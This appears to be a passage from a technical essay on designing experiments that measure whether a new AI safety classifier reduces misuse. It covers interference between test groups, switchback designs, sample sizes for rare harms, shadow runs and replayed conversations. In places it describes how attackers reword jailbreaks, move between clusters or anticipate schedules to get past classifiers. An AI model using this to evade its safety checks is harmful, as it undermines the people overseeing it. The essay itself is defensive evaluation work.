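Companies that test recommendation algorithms have the same problem. These algorithms choose which videos, products or advertisements to show people, and they learn from what people click on. In an ordinary A/B test, both versions usually learn from everyone's clicks. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In the simplest version of their model, where half of the users have each algorithm and the data from either one help both equally,

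bias = w × (γ₀ − γ₁)

Here γ₁ is how much training on the new version's data changes the outcome, γ₀ is how much training on the old version's data changes it, and w measures how strongly each user's data affects other users' results. In the table, w is 1, γ₁ is −4 and γ₀ is 0, so the bias is +4. If the two versions produce equally useful data, the bias is zero.

In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that pooled data could make an algorithm look nearly ten times as popular as it would be on its own. They also analysed a real test in which a large service, dividing its traffic by country, gave a quarter of it an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Engagement with new content also rose in countries that kept the old algorithm, especially those whose viewers shared interests with viewers in the treated countries. The researchers acknowledge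 that this comparison isn't fully rigorous, because countries with similar tastes may have changed together for other reasons.

Full launches provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that changes at the gaming company Roblox tended to do better after launch than in tests. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in two tests, but measured results improved after both launches. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, and that the recommendation algorithm then learned from the extra clicks. Other changes at the time of the launches could also have contributed.

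Pooled data can even make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses algorithms that repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality. A "greedy" algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can settle on a poor option and never identify a better one, so its losses grow in proportion to the length of the experiment. If it shares data with an algorithm that keeps trying all the options, it learns which is best from the other algorithm's trials. Its total losses then stay below a fixed limit while the other algorithm's keep growing, so the test favours the greedy one. The test ranks the two algorithms correctly if the worse one's fault is that it experiments too much.

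A very strict classifier resembles the greedy algorithm because it blocks every doubtful request, so the developer never sees how those conversations would have ended and has little evidence about which were harmless. A more permissive classifier lets some of them through, and reviewers can then label them. If the developer trains the strict classifier on those labels, it will wrongly block fewer requests as the experiment runs, but it might not improve in this way after a full launch.

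### Freezing the classifiers or separating their data

The easiest way to prevent this is to stop retraining both classifiers until the experiment ends, but then neither can adapt to a new jailbreak for several weeks. The estimate also leaves out any later improvement the new classifier would make by learning from its own traffic. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) compared this approach with three others in a simulated video service, using the proportion of short videos that people watched as the outcome.

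| Training during the test | Average error | Spread between tests (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions train on all data | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| No retraining | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Each version trains on its own data | −0.003 | 0.015 |
| Each version gives more weight to data like its own | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Separating the data removed most of the average error but made individual tests much less reliable. When Si compared two identical algorithms trained on separate data, the usual significance test found a difference in 94 percent of simulations instead of the expected 5 percent. The test treats users as independent, but everyone in a group depends on the same trained model, so random variation in training affects them all. The weighted method did better, but its false positive rate on this outcome was still 45 percent. A switchback has the same weakness, because a classifier that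 has learned badly makes the same mistakes in every cluster where it runs.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of software that bids for advertising space, in which models trained on separate data did hardly any better than models trained on pooled data. A reference model trained without interference paid 19.58 per click in local currency, compared with 9.73 for the pooled-data model and 10.74 for the separate-data model. A model trained with the paper's best method, which discarded only the pooled records on which the other model had bid higher, paid 20.02. But the test covered one advertiser for three days, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the reference model (13.33 to 32.16) and the pooled-data model (5.95 to 20.08) overlap.

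For a four-week experiment, freezing both classifiers seems best. The developer can still end the experiment early if a serious new jailbreak appears. It should also hold back smaller fixes that would reach every cluster, such as retraining the underlying model to refuse requests that the new classifier has found.

### Shared computers and shared staff

If flagged requests go to a fallback model and the clusters share one copy of it, a new classifier that flags more requests can slow down the fallback model's answers in every cluster. Some requests in the control clusters will then time out, including some misuse that would have succeeded. This lowers the misuse rate in the control clusters and shrinks the new classifier's measured benefit. The experiment also understates the added delay for honest users, because those in the control clusters wait longer too, much like the customers in both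 halves of DoorDash's hypothetical A/B test.

For most services this effect is probably small. In the invented service from earlier, lowering the threshold raised wrongful flags from 1,000 to 2,000 per million conversations, which is only 0.2 percent of traffic. The effect would matter more if the developer had reserved little capacity for the fallback model, or if each flagged request were a long programming task.

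A shared team of reviewers is more likely to become overloaded. Suppose the service handles 10 million conversations a day, and the old classifier would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them and the new one about 20,000. The team can check 10,000 flags a day and bans accounts when a flag is correct. If every cluster uses the old classifier, the team can check nearly all the flags. If each classifier handles half the traffic, there are about 15,000 flags and the team can check two thirds of them. The experiment then overstates the new classifier's benefit for two reasons. First, some attackers in the control clusters escape a ban, which raises the misuse rate there. Second, the team could check only half of the flags after a full launch, so the new classifier would do worse than it did in the experiment.

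The developer can largely avoid this by giving each group of clusters its own reviewers and fallback capacity, in the proportions that a full launch would allow. It can also switch the whole system at once. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* calls this one of the most widely used remedies when customers compete for limited capacity. It also finds that the standard analysis of such experiments wastes information, and a mathematical model of the queue can make the estimate considerably more accurate.

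### Larger clusters

Displacement is harder to prevent because the developer doesn't control where attackers go. But the developer can merge clusters that share many users, so that people who move between them face the same classifier. If three quarters of the displaced misuse in the two-region example had moved within a merged cluster, only 0.5 cases per 100,000 would have reached a control cluster, and the estimate would have been −8.5 instead of −10.

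Merging clusters makes the estimate less precise, because fewer clusters remain over which to average out local events. In *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs for Designing Simultaneous Temporal Experiments*, Xiong, Chin and Taylor compare merging clusters to choosing the period length, which involves the same trade-off between bias and chance error.

Police researchers sometimes use a buffer instead. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) left control areas out of the main analysis if they bordered a treated hot spot. There was no sign that crime was displaced to the areas next to hot spots, and it seemed to fall slightly there, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.082). A developer has no map showing which clusters are neighbors, so it would have to use linked accounts to find out which clusters attackers combine. The most careful attackers are the least likely to have accounts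 that the developer can link.

Stolen keys weaken the case for using enterprise customers as clusters. According to the September report, criminals stole AI API keys from companies they attacked and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone with keys from several companies can choose among several clusters, which the companies' own employees cannot do.

### Clustered switchbacks and the cost of having many neighbours

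In *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference*, Jia, Kallus and Yu (2023) worked out how accurate a switchback with several clusters can be when the clusters affect one another. They assume that the experimenter knows which people can affect each other's outcomes, and that carryover fades quickly. Their estimate weights outcomes the same way as the minimax design's, but uses a person's outcome only if every cluster that could affect it has had the same version for long enough.

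Apart from constants and logarithms, the mean squared error is at most

(t / T) × (P × 4ᵈ / N²)

The first factor depends on t, the time that carryover takes to fade, and T, the length of the experiment. The second depends on N, the number of people; d, the largest number of clusters that can affect one person; and P, the number of pairs of people whose outcomes depend on at least one common cluster. The first factor is the error bound for switching the whole system together, and the second is similar to the bound for assigning each cluster once and never switching it. If each factor were 0.1, combining the two approaches would reduce the bound to 0.01.

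The 4ᵈ factor becomes a serious problem when clusters have many neighbours. Suppose a developer has 20 clusters and 28 one-day periods, which makes 560 cluster-periods, and tosses a coin to choose the old or new classifier for each. If attackers in each cluster also use three others, an outcome can be used to measure the new classifier only when all four clusters have it. This has a 1 in 16 chance, which leaves about 35 cluster-periods. If carryover lasts a day, all four clusters must also have had the new classifier the day before. The chance falls to 1 in 256, which leaves only about two cluster-periods.

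If attackers can move between any of the 20 clusters, all 20 must run the same version. With daily coin tosses, they would all get the new classifier about once in a million days, so the developer might as well switch the whole service together. Jia and colleagues recommend this when connections are dense and carryover fades quickly. When connections are sparse and carryover lasts, they recommend separate clusters that rarely or never switch. Neither design suits organised attackers well, because they have many connections and remember what they learn.

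### Changing how many clusters have the new classifier

A developer that can't prevent interference can try to measure it by changing the share of traffic that has the new classifier. In the next table, the new classifier again prevents 8 cases per 100,000 conversations wherever it runs, and 2 of those 8 move to a cluster with the old classifier.

| Share of traffic with the new classifier | Rate with the new classifier | Rate with the old classifier | Difference | Rate for the whole service |
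|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 20.2 | −8.2 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 12 | 22 | −10 | 17 |
| 90% | 12 | 38 | −26 | 14.6 |
| 100% | 12 | – | – | 12 |

When only a small share of clusters has the new classifier, displaced misuse is spread over many control conversations and hardly changes the control rate. As that share grows, the displaced misuse is concentrated in fewer control clusters and raises their rate more. A difference between treatment and control rates that grows with the share is therefore a sign of displacement. If the control rate falls instead, the likely causes are pooled training or attackers giving up everywhere.

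The rate for the whole service is a useful check on the sign of the effect. Suppose the new classifier prevented nothing and pushed all 8 cases into other clusters. With half the traffic on each version, the difference would be −16, which would look like a large improvement, but the rate for the whole service would stay at 20. Li and colleagues propose a similar check for algorithms that share data, which is to see whether overall results get worse as the apparent winner gets more traffic. If they do, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm.

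Predicting the effect of a full launch from these results is harder. Between 10 and 90 percent, the service's rate falls along a straight line that would reach 14 at 100 percent, which implies an effect of −6. But in this example the rate drops to 12, because the last step leaves misusers no cluster with the old classifier to move to. To measure the full effect, the developer would have to include periods in which every cluster has the new classifier and periods in which every cluster has the old one.

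This design also makes less use of period constants. The treated share is the same for every cluster in a period, so a constant for that period absorbs any effect the share has on all clusters alike. The developer must therefore compare different periods to see how the control rate depends on the share, and a new jailbreak could distort the comparison. Many companies raise the share step by step during a launch, which makes this worse because any trend in misuse will look like an effect of the share. Choosing the share at random for each period is better, though a developer with four clusters of equal size can choose only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.

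### Switching everything together

If the whole service switches at once, users cannot find a cluster with a different classifier. In the two-region example, both regions would have a rate of 12 under the new classifier and 20 under the old one, which gives the correct effect of −8. However, the analysis loses the simultaneous comparison, so it can no longer include period constants.

Switching all clusters together removes displacement between clusters and competition between them for capacity, but it turns the other kinds of interference into carryover. Attackers can wait for the old classifier to return, and a wording that someone discovers on Monday still works on Tuesday. With pooled training, each classifier can also learn from the days when the other was running.

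A sensible compromise is to switch the whole service in most periods and split it in a few. If the estimated effect were −8 in the whole-service periods and −10 in the split periods, the difference would estimate displacement. Because misuse is rare and variable, the developer might not be able to distinguish a difference of 2 from chance, but it could rule out a very large one.

### Misuse that moves to another company

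None of these designs can account for people who move to another company's model. Suppose the new classifier prevents 8 cases of misuse per 100,000 conversations, but in 3 of those cases the person succeeds with another company's model. The developer's estimate of −8 is correct for its own service, but total misuse falls by only 5 cases.

Research on social media suggests that such moves are common enough to matter. *The Great Ban* (2024) reports that 15.6 percent of affected users left Reddit after it banned a large number of communities. Some probably joined other sites, and some may have stopped posting. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two banned communities that moved to new sites. It suggests that a ban may produce a smaller but more extreme community elsewhere, although toxicity rose in only one of the two.

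People who leave can also bring problems back. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) studied about 70,000 users from three banned communities. Those who took part in the communities' new sites while still using Reddit became more toxic on Reddit than similar users who didn't take part in the new sites, and the effect grew with time. An attacker who practises on a less protected model could likewise return with a better technique. But friendships and shared opinions hold these communities together, whereas someone who only wants a working program may switch models more readily and have less reason to come back.

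The developer would need other companies' data to measure how much misuse moves to their services. Anthropic already shares information with other companies about the cases it finds. If another company counted misuse on its own service each day, the two companies could check whether that count rose on days when the developer had randomly switched to the new classifier. This would miss people who took more than a few days to move or who moved to a model running on their own computer.

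## How much data a rare outcome requires

A large AI service can handle millions of conversations a day and still produce little evidence about a new safety classifier. In a switchback, the developer assigns versions to whole cluster-periods, so a fraud campaign that hits a cluster on Tuesday affects only the results for the version running there that day. Liu and Zhong give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a fare on 20,000 requests but randomizes the fare only once per 1,000 requests, so it has only 20 independent assignments.

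A developer should therefore estimate how much data it needs before starting the experiment. The usual standard is a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. This means the analysis would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time if the classifiers were equally good, and would detect the effect the developer hopes to find 80 percent of the time if the new classifier had that effect.

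### Counting conversations and counting cluster-periods

Suppose the new classifier lowers completed misuse from 20 to 16 per 100,000 conversations. If every conversation were independent, the number to grade under each version would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.0002 and p₂ is 0.00016. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. This gives 7.84 × 0.00036 / 0.00004², or about 1.76 million conversations per version, containing roughly 350 cases under the old classifier and 280 under the new one. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have enough traffic in about eight hours.

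Now suppose the developer treats cluster-periods as the units. Even on the same version, their misuse rates differ. Let σ be the standard deviation of the differences that remain after the cluster and period constants, and δ the effect to detect. If half of the cluster-periods get each version, the total number needed is

M = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

If σ is 6 per 100,000 and δ is 4, M is 4 × 7.84 × 36 / 16, or about 71 cluster-periods. With four clusters and daily periods, the experiment takes 18 days instead of eight hours. Detecting a fall of 8 would take 18 cluster-periods, but detecting a fall of 2 would take 282, or about ten weeks with four clusters.

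The figure of 71 applies if the developer grades enough conversations to know each cluster-period's rate almost exactly. A smaller sample may contain too many or too few misuse cases by chance, which adds to the variation.

| Conversations graded per cluster-period | Cluster-periods needed | Total graded |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 141 | 7 million |
| 500,000 | 78 | 39 million |
| 5 million | 71 | 360 million |

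Grading more than about 500,000 conversations per cluster-period adds almost no information. In this example, one cluster-period can never provide more information than 50,000 independent conversations would. Seventy-one cluster-periods can therefore provide at most as much information as about 3.5 million independent conversations, which is the total the first formula gives.

Carryover makes the experiment longer. If each version must run for three days so that the developer can drop the first as a burn-in, 71 cluster-periods take 54 days with four clusters. The two remaining days in each period may provide little more information than one would, because a campaign that raises misuse on one day often continues on the next.

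Unequal cluster sizes lengthen the experiment further. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* shows that when every conversation has equal weight, the variance from shocks shared within a cluster-period grows by a factor of 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of the cluster-periods' sizes divided by their mean. If one cluster has 70 percent of the traffic and three others have 10 percent each, the factor is 2.08, and the developer needs about 147 cluster-periods instead of 71. In the paper's example, with 20 observations per cluster-period and a cv of 1.5, a switchback needs 14 times as much data as an A/B test. Giving each cluster equal weight avoids this increase, but the estimate then doesn't measure the effect on total misuse.

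### When a few people cause most of the misuse

A standard deviation of 6 may be too low, because a few people can account for much of the misuse. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied nonconsensual sexualised images of real people that users of X made with its chatbot, Grok. They confirmed 1,526 cases by 839 users in a sample of about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok produced an image. The nine most active users were responsible for 309 cases, or 20 percent, and the 170 users with more than one case were responsible for 56 percent.

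This concentration makes the total much less predictable. If people act independently, each person adds the square of their number of cases to the variance of the total. A person with one case adds 1, while nine people with about 34 cases each add more than 10,000 between them. If all of each person's cases fell under one version of a classifier, the variance would be at least 8.6 times as large as if 1,526 different people had one case each, and the 1,526 cases would be about as informative as 177 cases from separate people. Someone who was active under both versions would distort the comparison less. Other kinds of misuse may be more or less concentrated. Model copying is an extreme case, because three companies were behind the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

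One misuse campaign can move the estimate more than the classifier change does. Suppose a cluster normally has 200 cases of completed misuse in a million conversations a day, and one operator obtains 2,000 more prohibited answers there in a single day. The cluster's rate rises from 20 to 220 per 100,000 conversations. In a balanced experiment with 72 cluster-periods, the estimate moves by 2/72 of that increase, or about 5.6 per 100,000, which is more than the effect of 4 per 100,000 the developer is trying to detect.

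The developer can limit this damage by deciding in advance to count at most, say, five cases per operator per day. The same campaign would then raise the rate by only 0.5. However, the capped count would miss a real benefit if the new classifier cut a large operator's total from 2,000 answers a day to 200. The cap also works only if the developer can link an operator's accounts, since someone who spreads 2,000 requests over 2,000 unlinked accounts would be counted as 2,000 operators.

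### Standard errors that allow for shared shocks

Suppose a developer grades 3.5 million conversations, as the first formula recommends, but takes them from only eight cluster-periods. If it treats the conversations as independent, it will find a significant difference about half the time even when the classifiers are equally good. In Sneider's test on DoorDash's deliveries, the same mistake produced false positives 62 percent of the time.

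The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, has to allow for the shocks that conversations share. Tang and Huang (2019), in *Analyzing Switchback Experiments by Cluster Robust Standard Error*, describe how DoorDash came to do this. The clustered variance of the estimate is

Var(β̂) ≈ Σ_g (Σᵢ xᵢeᵢ)² / (Σ xᵢ²)²

where x is the adjusted treatment, e is the part of an outcome that the regression doesn't explain, and g is a unit of assignment, here a cluster-period. The formula adds up the errors within each cluster-period before squaring them. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If a campaign pushes them all in the same direction, the sum is large and the standard error grows.

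Tang and Huang also approximate how much the ordinary variance understates the true one. When everyone in a unit has the same version, the true variance should be 1 + ρ(n − 1) times the ordinary one, where n is the number of observations per unit and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same unit. In the example with a σ of 6, ρ is only 0.00002, but with 500,000 graded conversations per cluster-period, the factor is 11, so the correct standard error is 3.3 times the ordinary one.

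The simplest alternative is to calculate one rate per cluster-period and analyse those rates. Sneider preferred a multilevel model because it reached significance about 30 percent sooner than an analysis of region-window averages. Seven months later, Tang and Huang reported an experiment in which the multilevel model gave a statistically significant effect of −0.22, although the treatment average was 0.26 above the control average. They attributed the discrepancy to the model's assumption that differences between units follow a normal distribution. Misuse would probably violate that assumption more than delivery times do, because an occasional campaign produces a far larger spike than a normal distribution would predict.

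Clustered standard errors don't need that assumption, but they are reliable only with many groups. The intervals that Pankratev found too narrow with ten clusters allowed errors to be correlated throughout each cluster, so they were based on only ten groups. Grouping errors by cluster-period would give 280 groups in a four-week experiment with ten clusters. This is justifiable if the developer randomizes each cluster-period separately and carryover is negligible. If each assignment lasts three days, those three days belong in one group.

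### A test based on the coin tosses

When there are few assignments, a developer can calculate significance from the coin tosses that set the schedule. The classic randomisation test assumes that misuse would have been the same under every possible schedule, which is too strong when there is carryover. Switching between two classifiers could change misuse by confusing attackers for a day, even if both would have the same misuse rate in permanent use.

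The conditional randomisation test that Liu and Zhong first posted in February 2026 avoids this problem. It tests only the hypothesis that, in each period, using the new classifier permanently would give the same outcome as using the old one permanently. In the following invented experiment, a developer tosses a coin each day to choose which classifier the whole service uses. The developer assumes in advance that carryover lasts one day, and divides the 12 days into two-day sections.

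| | Days 1–2 | Days 3–4 | Days 5–6 | Days 7–8 | Days 9–10 | Days 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | New, new | Old, new | Old, old | New, new | New, old | Old, old |
| Misuse rate on the second day | 13 | Not used | 21 | 11 | Not used | 19 |

The developer keeps the four sections that had the same version on both days and drops the first day of each. If the hypothesis is true, day 2's rate of 13 would have been the same with the old classifier on both days. Day 4 followed a switch, so the hypothesis doesn't determine what its rate would have been with a different history. The developer therefore leaves out the sections that mixed versions.

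Next, it subtracts 16, the rate it expected from earlier data, leaving −3, 5, −5 and 3. The test statistic is the new classifier's total minus the old one's, divided by two: [(−3 − 5) − (5 + 3)] / 2 = −8.

The developer then recalculates the statistic for every possible result of the tosses, keeping the four rates as they are. Each of the four sections could have had either version, so there are 16 equally likely combinations. For example, if days 1–2 and days 5–6 had swapped versions, the statistic would be 0. Only the actual combination gives −8 or lower, so the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625.

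The result is about as favourable to the new classifier as possible, but it is not significant at the 5 percent level. A one-sided test needs at least five usable sections, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/32. A four-week experiment with daily tosses has 14 two-day sections, each with a one-half chance of being usable, so the chance of getting fewer than five usable sections is 9 percent. If carryover lasts six days, the developer has to run each version for at least a week. Four weeks then provide only four sections, so no result can be significant.

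In Liu and Zhong's simulations, the test's false positive rate stayed close to 5 percent even when the noise included extreme outliers, which makes the test attractive for misuse data. It also works with any number of assignments, whereas clustered standard errors need many. But it is valid only if the developer has assumed a long enough carryover and nobody anticipates the schedule. A developer with several clusters that don't affect one another could reassign each cluster's sections in the same way, which would provide many more combinations.

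### Using earlier data to reduce the noise

A developer needs fewer cluster-periods if it can predict part of the variation in misuse and subtract that prediction from the measured outcome. Pankratev compared three ways of doing this in simulated switchbacks with 200 clusters.

| Method | What it uses | Reduction in variance | Cluster-periods needed instead of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPED | Outcomes from before the experiment | 20% | 57 |
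| CUPAC | A machine-learning prediction of each outcome | 75% | 18 |
| Doubly robust | The same prediction, plus a correction for chance imbalances in assignment | 79% | 15 |

The last column applies the simulated reductions to the earlier calculation. A developer measuring misuse should expect smaller reductions. In the simulations, the machine-learning prediction explained half of the variation in individual outcomes. When it explained 15 percent, CUPAC reduced the variance by only about 28 percent, and predicting which day a fraud group will strike is presumably harder than predicting a delivery time. The simulations also used a baseline analysis without cluster or period constants, and those constants would already have removed some of the same variation. With only ten clusters, the doubly robust method was less precise than CUPAC because it had too little data to estimate its correction.

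The classifier must not affect anything the prediction uses. The number of blocked attempts that day might predict completed misuse well, but the new classifier changes that number, so adjusting for it could remove part of the effect. The day of the week and each cluster's misuse rate before the experiment are safe choices. The previous day's misuse rate is riskier because it partly depends on which version ran that day.

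The developer can also use old data to check the power calculation. It can apply made-up schedules to weeks when the classifier didn't change, lower the misuse rate by 4 per 100,000 in the "new" periods, and count how often its planned analysis detects the fall. Xiong and colleagues did something similar with effects estimated from earlier ride-sharing experiments, but a developer running its first switchback wouldn't have such estimates.

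### Grading suspicious conversations more often

If completed misuse occurs in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 100,000 contains only about 20 cases, and nearly all the conversations the grader reads are harmless. The developer can instead sample a larger share of suspicious conversations and give each one less weight. Each case the grader finds then counts as 1/π cases, where π is the probability that the conversation enters the sample.

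Suppose a service has 10 million conversations in a day, including 2,000 cases of completed misuse. An automated score marks 100,000 conversations as suspicious, including 1,600 of the misuse cases. The developer can grade 100,000 conversations in total.

| Suspicious conversations graded | Other conversations graded | Cases found | Standard deviation of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (as in a random sample) | 99,000 | 20 | 4.5 |
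| 20,000 | 80,000 | 323 | 2.4 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 1,440 | 6.3 |

The middle option is as precise as a random sample more than three times its size. The last option finds the most cases but is less precise than a random sample. It usually misses all 400 cases among the other conversations, and any case it does find there counts as 990.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system like this in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. In three policy areas, favouring risky posts raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6 to 11. In a simulation, moderate use of the risk score made the confidence interval 46 percent narrower, while very heavy use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did. Making the score less accurate left the estimates almost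 unbiased but widened the interval by up to 63 percent.

The classifier under test is a poor source for the score because the developer would then least often sample the cases that the classifier missed. A separate model that stays the same throughout the experiment would be better.

More efficient grading reduces only the sampling noise. In the earlier example with 50,000 graded conversations per cluster-period, a sample as efficient as the middle option would cut the number of cluster-periods needed from 141 to about 90. No sampling method could cut it below 71, because misuse itself varies from day to day.

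### Harms too rare to count

For the most dangerous misuse, such as serious help with a biological weapon, the developer would probably find no cases. Finding none still puts an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit of about 3/n. Meta, which publishes estimates of how often people see posts that break its rules, also reports only an upper limit for the rarest violations.

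If the grader finds no cases in 1.76 million conversations, the upper limit on the rate is 1.7 cases per million. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that allows up to 17 cases a day, or about 6,200 a year. If the grader catches only 80 percent of cases, the limit rises to 21 a day. To rule out more than one case a year, the developer would have to grade about 11 billion conversations, which is three years of the service's entire traffic.

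Even these limits assume that cases occur independently. If they come in campaigns, it is safer to count cluster-periods. If the new classifier runs in 36 cluster-periods and a perfect grader reads every conversation without finding a case, the developer can conclude only that such cases occur in at most about 8 percent of cluster-periods.

Comparing the two classifiers is harder still, because finding no cases under either one doesn't show which is better. If they were equally good and had equal traffic, the probability that five cases would all occur under the old classifier is 1/32, which is low enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test would need six. The developer would therefore have to let at least five or six people obtain catastrophic help before it could show statistically that the new classifier had prevented any. This is a further reason not to switch protections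 against such harms. Anthropic's September report uses individual case studies to examine biological misuse, and these can show how someone got past a safeguard without estimating how often it happens.

The alternative is a proxy, a more common outcome that stands in for the rare one. For biological weapons, it might be the number of users who obtain detailed answers about techniques that have both medical and military uses. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy to make experiments cheaper at Pinterest. An automated signal is compared with high-quality labels in advance, then used to estimate how much of the content in each arm of an experiment has the attribute being measured.

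A proxy works only if its relationship to the real outcome is the same under both versions of the classifier. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* similarly notes that every method of estimating prevalence from a classifier's scores depends on some part of the relationship between scores and true labels staying stable. A new safety classifier could easily change the proxy's relationship to harm. Suppose that under the old classifier, 100 users per million conversations obtain a dual-use answer, and one in 10,000 of those users goes on to cause serious harm. The new classifier reduces the 100 to 50, but the users it stops are all curious students. Any dangerous users are still among the 50, so one in 5,000 now causes serious harm. The proxy has fallen by half, but the expected harm hasn't changed.

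A useful proxy would therefore have to be common enough to measure, and the people behind it would have to respond to the classifier much as the rare dangerous users do. The grader would also have to measure it without relying on the classifier's flags. Pinterest can check its signal against real violations, but a developer has almost no completed catastrophic cases to check against. The developer could at least ask paid testers whether the techniques that get dual-use answers past each classifier also work for the most dangerous requests. If the techniques work for both kinds of request under the old classifier but only for dual-use requests under the new one, the proxy will understate the improvement.

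## Shadow runs, replayed conversations and before-and-after comparisons

A switchback experiment that measures a rare outcome takes weeks or months, so a developer should try faster methods first. AI companies already score live traffic with classifiers that can't yet block anything, replay stored conversations, pay people to attack their systems, and compare figures from before and after a launch. Some of these methods are more precise than a switchback, but the most precise ones don't measure how people react when a classifier blocks them.

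### Running the new classifier silently

In a shadow run, both classifiers score the same live traffic, but only the old one can block it. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A probe that uses little compute passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The whole system had a flag rate of 0.05 percent, which would be 87 percent lower than the 0.38 percent they give for the 2025 system.

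The two rates in that comparison are not directly comparable. The 0.38 percent comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a chemical-weapons classifier on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It is the increase in refusals over the model alone, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.073 percent for their own implementation of the older design, which is a closer comparison and implies a fall of about a third. Two of their intermediate designs had even lower flag rates, 0.038 and 0.036 percent. A lower flag rate can mean fewer false positives or more missed misuse, so it doesn't show which design is best.

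A shadow run is much more informative if a grader labels the conversations. Suppose a developer runs a retrained classifier silently on a million conversations containing 100 misuse attempts. Suppose also that the grader finds all 100, and that every attempt that gets past the classifier results in the prohibited help.

| | New classifier would block | New classifier would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier blocked | 76 | 4 |
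| Old classifier allowed | 14 | 6 |

The old classifier let 20 attempts through and the new one would have let through 10, so the predicted effect is −10 per million conversations. Both classifiers scored the same conversations, so a fraud campaign or a police operation can't bias the comparison by happening during one classifier's periods. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 1.3 million conversations, compared with about 4.7 million in total if each version had its own separate conversations. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. If one operator sent all 14 requests that only the new classifier would stop, the evidence is much weaker.

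The prediction also assumes that people behave the same way under either classifier. A shadow run can't test this because the new classifier doesn't block anyone during it. If 6 of the 14 people the new classifier would stop reworded their requests and succeeded, a launch would prevent 4 cases per million instead of the predicted 10. If a block instead discouraged people from making further requests that would have succeeded, a launch would prevent more than 10.

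Honest users respond to blocks too. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, suggests that people edit their message and try again. So some of the wrongful blocks that a shadow run counts would delay a user by only a minute.

A shadow run tends to overstate the new classifier's advantage. The 20 attempts that got past the old classifier include wordings that attackers found by trial and error, and nobody has yet searched for weaknesses in the new one. The developer can estimate the size of this bias by swapping the classifiers' roles after the launch, so that the new one blocks and the old one scores silently. If the new classifier's advantage is much smaller then, attackers have probably adapted to it.

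The grader is still the hard part. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate that needs little compute and that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. On Fable 5, this catches 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

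At that rate, 100,000 conversations with 20 cases of completed misuse would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so the method is better suited to choosing conversations for closer grading than to counting misuse. Anthropic has also used it to improve its other classifiers, so it isn't an independent check on them. Because the model that held the conversation also assesses it, a classifier that sends more requests to a fallback model would also change which model grades those conversations.

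### Replaying old conversations

A shadow run can't show whether the model would have helped or refused in the 4 attempts that only the old classifier blocked, because the model never finished answering them. The developer can find out by replaying those conversations.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed replay to predict how a new model would behave. They take a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next response, and a fixed grader labels it. The share of responses labelled as misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

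Replay predicted the direction of change correctly more often than OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across nine kinds of prohibited content and three model releases, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and the usual test in 7 (54 percent). Across all tracked categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of changes that large.

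Predicting the size of a change was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level, though they were closer for 8 of the 11 categories that changed most. Accuracy also varied for compliance with requests about violent crime, one of the categories closest to completed misuse. Replay predicted GPT-5.4's rate exactly, at 15.9 per 100,000 responses. For GPT-5.2, it predicted that the rate would fall by more than half, but the rate rose from 19.7 to 24.9.

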